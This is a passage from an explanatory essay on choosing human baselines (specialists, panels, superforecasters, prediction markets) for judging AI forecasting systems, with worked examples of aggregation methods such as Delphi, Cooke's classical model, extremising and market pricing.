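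Yagudin is a successful competitive forecaster, so he had no obvious motive for playing down forecasters' advantage over experts. He and Leech spent only about two person-weeks on the review, and they call their conclusions mostly uncertain. They gave a 40% chance to the idea that specialists may do better in complex technical fields such as machine learning. This evidence is too thin to infer that an AI that beats superforecasters would also beat specialists, so an evaluator who wants to claim that has to test the AI against specialists.

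### The Michigan study of 30 ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), directly compares AI systems with people who have business experience. It covers 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. About twenty language models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which projects would raise the most. They all made their predictions while the campaigns were still open, so no one could look up the answers.

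The models, managers and investors all read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers hired the managers through the survey site Prolific and paid them $7.50 each. Each manager compared three pairs, and the researchers combined the managers' choices into a single ranking. Each investor ranked all thirty projects from printed summaries, on camera and without using any technology, for $400 and the chance of $400 more.

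The study's main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the actual order and around 0 when the prediction is no better than random. The study also reports how much each evaluator's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
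| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The best model clearly ranked the projects better than the managers did (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less secure (p = 0.063). Csaszar and colleagues count this as significant because they use a 10% threshold, but it would miss the more usual 5%. They also report in their summary that the strongest human got roughly 60% of pairs right, but in the results section they give 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

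Gemini was also the best of about twenty models, so some of its lead may have been luck. In a second round with 26 new projects, its correlation was about 0.63, and a version of GPT-5 scored higher, at about 0.69. Both are still good scores, but no managers or investors took part in the second round, so it doesn't show how the models compare with people.

The managers did poorly on the first two measures but beat every investor on the third. This is because two of the thirty projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the top five. Anyone who put both among their five favourites scored at least 78%, and the best investor must have included only one of them. An evaluator testing whether people can spot rare successes would therefore have only two successes to test them on.

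It is doubtful whether the three investors were specialists in the task. They were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting or venture capital. The outcome depended on what Kickstarter's backers would pay for, so someone who runs crowdfunding campaigns might have done better. The summaries may also have put people at a disadvantage, because GPT-5, one of the competitors, wrote them, and they left out the pictures and videos that people normally use to judge a product. The study supports a claim that the leading models beat business-trained people at ranking crowdfunding projects from short written summaries, but not that they beat investors choosing companies with full access to the founders and accounts.

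### Choosing between specialists who disagree

The investors' scores also show why a single specialist is an unreliable baseline. Their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, even though their backgrounds were similar. A company hiring one of them couldn't have told from their CVs how well that investor would score, and an AI with a correlation of 0.3 would have been better or worse than the investor depending on which one the company chose.

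Specialists disagree on contested questions, so an evaluator can't avoid choosing among them by looking for the mainstream view. For example, three economists and an AI system might forecast whether teenage employment will be lower a year after an American state raises its minimum wage. The economist with the best credentials, a professor at a famous university, gives a probability of 80%. The most cited researcher on the subject says 30%, though many of those citations come from critics. An obscure bank economist with the best record of predicting employment figures says 55%. The AI says 60%. If employment falls, the AI gets a better Brier score than the researcher and the bank economist but a worse one than the professor. If employment doesn't fall, the AI beats only the professor. Choosing one of the three economists as the baseline beforehand therefore partly determines whether the AI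 outperforms it.

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts. The first is the experts' arguments. A layperson usually can't check technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This is some evidence that the one who answers them knows more, though a quick and polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

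Agreement among other experts is also evidence, but only if they reach their views at least partly independently. To see why, write $H$ for a claim, $X$ for the event that one expert accepts it and $Y$ for the event that another does. The more likely their joint agreement is when the claim is true than when it is false, the more it supports the claim. This ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not } H)} .$$

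Suppose each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, one expert's support doubles the odds and raises the probability to 67%. A second expert who judges independently doubles the odds again, which raises it to 80%. But if the second expert copies the first, the probability stays at 67%, even though the copier is as reliable as the original. A hundred copiers would add nothing either, so counting the experts who agree can mislead an evaluator who doesn't know how they formed their opinions.

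Credentials and ratings are a third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established experts award degrees to people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that those experts consider fundamental. Citations are arguably similar, since they show what other researchers pay attention to, and a mistaken paper can attract a lot of attention. Tetlock's results are another reason for caution, because his experts were highly qualified and extra years of experience didn't make them more accurate.

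Laypeople can often find out about an expert's interests and biases more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing about such interests helps when one expert has a financial interest and the other doesn't, but it is much less useful if a whole field shares a bias.

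Goldman thinks past accuracy may be the best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a layperson can infer that they know something without understanding how they know it. Past accuracy is therefore the natural criterion for forecasts, but harder to use for disputes about causes. The bank economist's success at predicting monthly employment figures doesn't show that she knows how many jobs a minimum wage destroys.

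Philosophers don't all accept that a layperson can work out which specialist to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem. An evaluator has an easier task, because they don't need to follow anyone's advice. They can test twenty specialists, publish all their scores and report how many the AI beat. A minister can then see how likely the AI is to be better than a specialist picked at random from that group, which is the relevant comparison for someone who has no good way of picking.

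### Combining a panel by average, median or Delphi

The minister may also be able to consult several specialists at once. The simplest way to combine their answers is to average them, and the average is often more accurate than most of the individual answers. In Tetlock's data, the average forecast of the foxes was more accurate than about 70% of foxes, and the average forecast of the hedgehogs was more accurate than 95% of hedgehogs. Collins reports that the two averages were about equally accurate, even though foxes were better individually. Hedgehogs made more extreme mistakes, but in different directions. A strong panel therefore may not need to consist of the strongest individuals.

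When a panel's answers are quantities, one extreme answer can pull the average far from the others. Suppose seven economists estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and their answers are 0, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 500,000. The average is about 88,000, more than twice the second-highest estimate. The median, or middle answer, is 20,000, and it would still be 20,000 if the last economist had said 5 million. This stability is an advantage if the extreme estimate is a slip or an eccentricity, but a drawback if that economist has noticed something the others missed.

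The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, gives such a person a chance to explain. Members first answer separately and write down their reasons. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the members answer again. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually takes the median as the panel's answer. Anonymity helps members change their minds and makes them less likely to defer to a famous professor. Collins lists Delphi among the techniques that can improve on a plain average.

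Delphi panel members' answers usually move closer together between rounds, but agreement alone doesn't make a panel more accurate. If three members begin at 30%, 50% and 70% and finish at 45%, 50% and 55%, the panel's average is 50% both times, so its Brier score doesn't change. The typical member may have improved by moving towards the average, but the panel improves only if the average moves towards the truth. This is more likely when members move because of a good argument than because they feel exposed. An evaluator who uses a Delphi panel as the human baseline should therefore score the first-round answers too, to see whether the discussion helped.

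### Cooke's classical model

Averages, medians and Delphi rounds all give each member equal weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke set out an alternative he called the classical model, which gives more weight to members who do well on a test. The test questions come from the panel's own field, and the organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the members don't. For each question, a member gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

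These three values create four intervals, which should contain the truth in 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of cases. Write $p_i$ for these target shares, and $s_i$ for the shares that a member achieves over $N$ test questions. The mismatch between them is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. For a reasonable number of questions it is approximately

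$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2ND\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to test whether counts fit a prediction. Calibration here has the same meaning as for probability forecasts, but a higher score is better. It runs from 0 to 1.

A member could get a good calibration score just by giving very wide intervals, so Cooke added a term for information. For each question, the organiser sets a background range that covers all the answers. Write $r_i$ for the share of that range that lies in a member's $i$-th interval. The information score for the question is

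$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

and the organiser averages it over all the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range, and rises as the intervals get narrower. Each member's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. The organiser can also set a minimum calibration score, below which a member gets no weight at all. The panel's answer is then the weighted average of the members' probability distributions.

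In this invented example, three specialists answer 20 test questions. Perfect counts for the four intervals would be 1, 9, 9 and 1. For simplicity, every background range runs from 0 to 100, and each specialist's information score is the same on every question.

| Specialist | Truths in each interval | Calibration | Low, middle and high values | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 20, 40, 60 | 0.56 | 82% |
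| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 30, 40, 50 | 1.15 | 18% |
| Carla | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 0.0009 | 38, 40, 42 | 2.58 | Under 1% |

Carla's intervals are a tenth as wide as Ana's, but the truth fell outside them on nine questions instead of the expected two. Her information score is more than four times Ana's, but her calibration score is about a thousandth of Ana's. In this model precision can't make up for serious overconfidence, so she has almost no influence on the panel.

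To test whether the weights help, researchers have to score the panel on questions they didn't use to set the weights, just as Metaculus scored its bot team on questions it hadn't used to select the bots. In 2008, Robert Clemen re-examined 14 of these panels this way and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in five. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke applied a more thorough version of the test to 33 later panels, and performance weights did better in 26, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke has an interest in the outcome, and the comparison used his own scoring method, but the evidence favours weighting when good test questions are available.

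Good test questions are hard to find for many contested subjects. An organiser could ask labour economists to estimate unpublished employment figures for towns, and the answers would show who knows the data and who is overconfident, but not whose theory of the minimum wage is correct. Two economists from opposing schools might get identical weights, which would leave the panel as divided as before.

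### Panels that split into two camps

A single number is a poor summary of a divided panel. Suppose eleven specialists estimate the probability of an event. Six from one school of thought say 10%, and five from a rival school say 80%. The median is 10%. If one person changes sides, the median jumps to 80%, while the average moves only from 42% to 48%. The median makes the panel look decisive when it is almost evenly split. The average is more stable, but none of the eleven specialists believes it.

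This can distort a comparison with AI. An AI's estimate of 45% is close to the panel's average, so it would score well on agreement with the panel, yet all eleven specialists would consider it badly wrong. Accuracy scores can mislead as well. The average of a split panel is always a hedge, so over many questions it avoids the worst penalties but never does very well. If the first school is usually right, its members will beat both the panel's average and an AI that hedges in the same way. An evaluator can reveal this by scoring each school separately and publishing the full spread of answers beside the combined one.

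The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), regularly asks several dozen prominent American economists whether they agree with a statement about policy. They answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The center publishes each economist's answer and the overall distribution, both unweighted and weighted by confidence.

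In February 2013, the panel considered whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain, while the rest gave no opinion or didn't answer. The median answer was "uncertain", so an AI system that gave that answer would have matched the median economist but differed from the roughly two-thirds of the panel who agreed or disagreed.

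Weighting panel members by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the most confident members aren't necessarily the most accurate. Collins concludes from Tetlock's study that expertise in a subject raises confidence more than it raises accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to overstate their ability to make long-range forecasts in their own fields. Cooke's weights are at least based on how members performed in a test.

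The 2013 survey also asked whether the costs of the increase were small enough, compared with the benefits to low-skilled workers who could find jobs, to make it a desirable policy. 47% agreed and only 11% disagreed. Although the economists were divided about the effect on jobs, they leaned clearly towards the policy, presumably because some expected job losses but thought the higher pay was worth it. An AI could match the panel on the second statement while disagreeing with most of its members about employment. The survey can show how closely an AI's opinions resemble those of leading economists, but not whose opinions are right.

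## Superforecaster teams as the baseline

Superforecasters are chosen for making accurate forecasts, whatever they do for a living, while specialists are usually chosen for a panel because of their degrees, posts and publications. The group came out of a research programme that ran from 2011 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA paid five university-based teams to collect probabilities from volunteers and combine them into the best forecasts they could, then scored all five on the same political and economic questions.

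The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won easily. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86% of its daily forecasts. The method outperformed the other teams by 40%, and the plain average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Project had over a million forecasts on more than 500 events by the end.

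### How the Project picked its top forecasters

Even the ordinary forecasters in the tournament weren't a cross-section of the public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the fullest account of the first two years, reports that volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the participants and found them above average in both intelligence and political knowledge.

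At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to twelve conditions. Each condition combined a type of training (none, scenario training or probability training) with a way of working (alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market). At the end of the year, they took the five best performers from each condition. They put these 60 people, whom they describe as the top 2%, into five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters.

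If the 60 owed their good first year to luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second. Some experts whom the Project consulted informally expected this. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts during the time a question was open. The scores use Brier's original scale, on which a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

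| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. A follow-up paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that their accuracy did not fall back towards the average for two years in a row. Individual membership did change, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein,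 Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a later study of another tournament, also treats forecasting skill as a stable trait.

The experiment can't show how much of the 60 superforecasters' lead came from ability they already had, because their circumstances changed too. They gained talented teammates and a flattering title. They also worked extremely hard, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question and answering 95 questions, compared with 1.6 and 61 in ordinary teams. The Project didn't keep a comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams, and Tetlock and colleagues list the effect of the label among the questions they still wanted to test. An evaluator who gives one superforecaster a single afternoon is therefore using a weaker baseline than the one in the table.

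### What training, teamwork and statistics added

The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start with how often the outcome had occurred in a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, then to average estimates from different sources and watch for overconfidence.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10% over no training, and that working in teams or markets improved it by about 10% over working alone. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly another 10% of the Project's advantage over its rivals. The largest gain, 35%, came from replacing a plain average with a better statistical method. These figures use different comparisons, so they don't add up to a 65% improvement.

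Working in teams improved forecasters' accuracy, even though people who talk to each other may start making the same mistakes. Team members shared news and challenged each other's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be slightly more accurate. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, a study of the teams' conversations, found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

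A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes the effects of both training and teamwork. It used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability. Once it controlled for other variables, the effects became much smaller, disappeared or reversed. The 2014 paper had already adjusted for the difficulty of the questions people chose and for how early and how often they forecast, so the disagreement is partly about which adjustments are right.

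In the reanalysis, traits associated with strategic responding also distinguished superforecasters from others. Superforecasters still scored better, but this makes it hard to say what their advantage consists of. Their lead might be smaller in a contest where everyone answers every question once, on the same day, because that format leaves less room for strategy and diligent updating.

### From separate estimates to one probability

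Each member of a superforecaster team makes an estimate, usually starting from a reference class, then posts reasons and reads everyone else's. Members revise their own forecasts as arguments and news come in, until the question closes. They don't have to agree on a number. In the 2019 account, frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

A formula then combines the latest forecasts. The Project's most successful rule gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records or greater effort. It worked with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If person $i$ states a probability $p_i$ and has a share $w_i$ of the total weight, the pooled odds are

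$$O = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}\right]^{a},$$

and the pooled probability is $O/(1+O)$. The part in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the odds. When the exponent $a$ is greater than 1, it pushes the probability away from 50% and towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremising. The Project estimated $a$ from data.

Suppose four people forecast whether two governments will sign a trade agreement by December. The weights here are invented.

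| Forecaster | Probability | Odds | Weight for record | Weight for recency | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 80% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Omar | 75% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Priya | 60% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Stefan | 40% | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

The plain average is 64%. Stefan has a strong record, but his forecast is old and gets little weight. The weighted odds are 2.63, or 72%. With $a = 2$, the formula squares the odds to 6.93, giving a final forecast of 87%. If the governments sign, the squared error is 0.13 for the plain average, 0.08 after weighting and 0.02 after extremising. If they don't, it rises from 0.41 to 0.53 and then to 0.76. Moving from 72% to 87% reduces the average squared error only if agreements like this one are signed more than about 80% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

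Extremising helps because an average can understate what a group knows. Imagine that an event starts at 50% and that three people each find a different clue that is three times as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. Each of them should say 75%, or odds of 3, so the average is 75%. But someone who had all three clues would multiply the odds by 3 three times, reaching 27, and say 96%. Raising the average's odds to the power of 3 gives the same answer. If all three people had found the same clue, 75% would have been right and the exponent should have been 1.

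Extremising is risky when forecasters share the same information. In the first year, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the rate at which such incidents had occurred in past four-month periods. Squaring the odds would have cut that to 6%, although nobody had any evidence beyond the base rate. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams, which had been lowering their probabilities as time passed, scored 1.44 on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31.

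Superforecasters in a team have already exchanged much of their evidence, so extremising should help them less than it helps strangers working alone. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Project, confirms that such algorithms generally haven't made superforecasters much more accurate. This fits a review by Atanasov (2023), which suggests that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method of combining their answers. An evaluator who extremises the human forecasts should apply the same correction to the AI system's forecasts, with both exponents set using earlier questions, because otherwise the comparison partly measures the effect of the formula.

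### The claim about intelligence analysts

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% spread through the press. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, wrote in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepts. The following April, The Washington Times (2014) described the contest as one between analysts and "average people", and said the best 1% of those people had beaten the analysts by 30%.

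Goldstein and colleagues compared the Project's pooled forecasts with the analysts' prediction market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The average daily Brier scores were 0.15 for the Project and 0.23 for the analysts, a difference of 34.7% before rounding. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, and Good Judgment says it doesn't know what he had seen.

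Much of that gap probably reflects how the Project pooled its forecasts, but Good Judgment has further evidence about the superforecasters themselves. The following year, the Project ran a market for superforecasters only and found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and its algorithm. The two results come from different years and questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the methods were equal, so the results don't show that a superforecaster market would also have beaten the analysts' market by about 35%. Good Judgment presents this as the closest available comparison and says that it has no direct one.

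The analysts' market also differs from the advice that intelligence agencies give. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared the market's forecasts with probabilities that readers inferred from the wording of 41 reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) find that the agencies have made negligible use of crowd forecasts in their reporting, and see such forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis rather than a replacement for it.

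### Who counts as a superforecaster

Superforecasters were originally defined by a cut-off in a ranking. A forum post, *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, quotes the objection that two percent of forecasters will always be in the top two percent. The selection method gives no evidence of a natural gap between the forecasters ranked 60th and 61st. The cut-off still picked out people who went on forecasting well, but whether someone earns the title depends partly on who else competed.

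The title "superforecaster" is now also a registered trademark of Good Judgment. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's chief executive, Hatch, says Metaculus's Pro Forecasters are good but are not superforecasters. He describes superforecasting as a team process that combines the forecasts of a diverse, trained group. To be considered for certification, a person must forecast at least 100 questions on the company's public site.

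Hatch has a commercial reason to restrict who uses the word, but he is right that the groups have different entrance requirements. Teamwork distinguishes them less clearly, because Metaculus's Pros also read each other's comments and Metaculus pools their forecasts. Only a contest on the same questions would show which group is more accurate. Titles can be misleading. Leech and Yagudin report that in another tournament, CSET Foretell, Yagudin's own team had a relative Brier score four times better than the official "top forecaster" team.

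*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared twelve language models with ten people whom Metaculus had paid to forecast because of their strong records there. Anyone who read only the title would have thought that the models had faced Good Judgment's superforecasters. The title of a later version calls the ten people "Expert Forecasters", which is better, though "expert" could wrongly suggest specialists in the subjects of the questions.

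Lu reports a score of 0.0225 for the forecasters, which is their median across questions, and 0.1352 for the best model, OpenAI's o3, which is an average. The forecasters' median equals the squared error of giving 85% to an event that happens, and it doesn't reflect how bad their worst misses were. Their average score was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. They answered 157 of the model's 334 questions, and the gap between the averages is only about one standard error, so these figures don't show that either side was better, let alone that the models fell far short, as the paper concludes.

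### Where this baseline is strong and where it is weak

The best argument for using superforecasters is that they have already passed a test much like the one the AI is taking. In Tetlock's earlier study, specialists' years of experience did not predict their accuracy, whereas a record of scored forecasts does predict future accuracy. In the 2014 paper, superforecasters were better than trained members of ordinary teams at both calibration and discrimination. An AI system that beats them on the same questions has outperformed people whose skill has been measured rather than inferred from their credentials.

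Superforecasters' record covers a limited range of questions. IARPA's questions were mostly about geopolitics and economics, such as oil prices, naval clashes and changes of leader. Success on these is weaker evidence that someone can judge a new drug's mechanism or a proposed reactor design. Superforecasters can read the specialist literature, but they may not notice what is missing from it. When the answer is likely to depend on technical knowledge, an evaluator should test specialists alongside them.

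Hatch names two more limits in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. He says superforecasters add little when good public probabilities already exist, as they do for oil prices, or when little public information is available, as when leaders act on classified material. An AI that matches superforecasters on oil prices may therefore have shown only that it can read the market as well as they can.

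They are also scarce and slow to consult. Telling the Future (2026) argues that decision-makers often need to explore many alternatives, and that convening human forecasters for each can be prohibitively slow and expensive. Evaluators are therefore tempted to reuse old forecasts, as ForecastBench does. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to enter a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, and says none has responded.

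Time limits the use of superforecasters as a baseline more than money does. Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year, so forecasters could build a track record quickly. No one has a comparable record on questions about the 2040s. An evaluator who uses superforecasters for those questions is assuming that skill at forecasting three months ahead extends to forecasting twenty years ahead.

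## Prediction markets as the baseline

A superforecaster team may need days to make an estimate, but anyone can look up a market price in seconds, and the price changes as news arrives. If the price is too low, anyone who notices can profit by buying, which pushes it up. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock describes the theory that markets should "always win" because they combine a crowd's knowledge most efficiently. If the theory were right, an AI system that matched the price would have matched the best human judgement available.

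### How trading turns beliefs into a price

A contract that pays $1 if an event happens is a bargain at 30 cents for someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance. Buyers push the price up, and people who think the event is less likely push it down by selling, until nobody wants to trade at the current price.

In some markets people trade only with each other. Others use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price after each purchase. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one used in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, where buying 100 contracts in a new market moved the price from 50% to about 60%.

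Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work out how the price relates to what traders believe. Suppose a trader has wealth $y$ and believes that the event has probability $q$, while the contract costs $\pi$. Each contract gains $1-\pi$ if the event happens and loses $\pi$ if it doesn't. Economists often model cautious people as valuing the logarithm of their wealth, so that halving it hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Such a trader chooses the number of contracts $x$ that maximises

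$$q\log\big(y + x(1-\pi)\big) + (1-q)\log\big(y - x\pi\big), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

A negative $x$ means selling. Someone has to sell every contract that someone else buys, so the traders' values of $x$ must add up to zero. Writing $y_j$ and $q_j$ for the wealth and belief of trader $j$, this happens only at the price

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_j y_j q_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

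The price in a prediction market is the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose three traders with $100 each put the chance of an event at 40%, 60% and 80%. At 60 cents, the first wants to sell 83 contracts, the third wants to buy 83, and the second doesn't want to trade. If the third trader had $400, the price would be 70 cents, even though nobody's belief had changed. Weighting by wealth improves the forecast if traders made their money by predicting accurately, but not if they brought it from elsewhere.

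### When the price isn't the average belief

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows how much depends on the traders' caution. The traders in his model care only about their expected winnings, so each stakes a whole budget on one side. If each has $1 and the contract price is $\pi$, those who bet on the event get $1/\pi$ contracts and those who bet against it get $1/(1-\pi)$. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, so the share of traders betting on the event must equal $\pi$.

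In October 2002, a contract that would pay if Saddam Hussein lost power by the following June cost 75 cents. In Manski's model, this price means 75% of traders thought the probability was above 75%. It doesn't show how far above, or what the other traders thought. If those 75% believed the probability was 76% and everyone else believed it was 0%, the average belief was about 57%. If those 75% were certain and everyone else believed it was 74%, the average was about 94%. In general, the average lies between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi - \pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the price in dollars.

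Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that such extreme combinations are unlikely. When they spread traders' beliefs evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, unless traders were as reckless as Manski assumed. They also examined the eve of the 2004 American election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that about 62% of people expected him to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief was close to 55%. But they concede that the price may not approximate the average belief when beliefs are widely spread, especially if traders fall into two camps. Beliefs could well be divided this way on contested questions.

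*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because supporters of markets claim only that prices predict well. This is right for scoring an AI system, since an evaluator compares the price with the outcome and it makes no difference whose belief the price represents. Manski's result matters when someone reports a price of 75 cents as evidence that traders think an event is 75% likely.

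### Where prices go wrong

Prediction markets rely on traders to correct wrong prices, and many questions attract few traders. In the Good Judgment Project's third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people to two play-money markets covering the same 147 questions. The market with an automated market maker had a Brier score of 0.211 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, and the market in which people traded only with each other had 0.245 (p = 0.024). The second market did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, though the link between the number of traders and accuracy was weak. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum level of trading in advance, because the last price in a quiet market may reflect one person's outdated opinion.

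Prices also tend to be too high for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 4 cents. Someone who bets against it puts up 96 cents and can expect to get back 99, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the bet isn't worth making, and the price can stay at four times the true probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that people who bet against longshots are more likely to run out of money, because they risk large stakes for small gains.

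An AI system could improve on the prices of a market with this bias just by extremising them, without knowing anything about the events. When Atanasov and colleagues applied this correction to the prices of a market for top forecasters, using an exponent that also worked best on the previous season's market, the Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. An AI that scored 0.165 would have beaten the original prices but not the corrected ones. The correction didn't help in another of the Project's markets, so the evaluator should compare the AI with both the original and the corrected prices.

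A badly wrong price on a distant question can survive for years, because betting against it ties up money until the question resolves. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by 2036, interest rates are 4%, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. A dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents now, so a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 41 cents, and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't is worth 27 cents. Someone who knows the true probability and wants only to maximise expected profit will buy the first contract if it costs less than 41 cents, or the second if it costs less than 27 cents, which means the first costs more than 73 cents. If the first costs between 41 and 73 cents, this person has no reason to trade. Play money may not remove the problem, since Atanasov and colleagues suggest that their traders may also have preferred to put their artificial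 currency into questions that would resolve soon.

Even a well-traded price estimates the chance that the exchange will pay out, which may differ from the chance that the event will happen in the ordinary sense. If a contract that pays when a ceasefire holds counts any reported shooting as a breach, it can trade at 20 cents even when traders are nearly certain that the ceasefire will broadly hold. Astral Codex Ten considers traders who exploit such wording a more serious problem than the rare traders who threaten journalists to influence a result. An AI that answers the everyday question will look inaccurate beside traders who have read the rules. The evaluator should give the AI the full rules and report questions with disputed resolutions separately.

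### Markets against polls of forecasters

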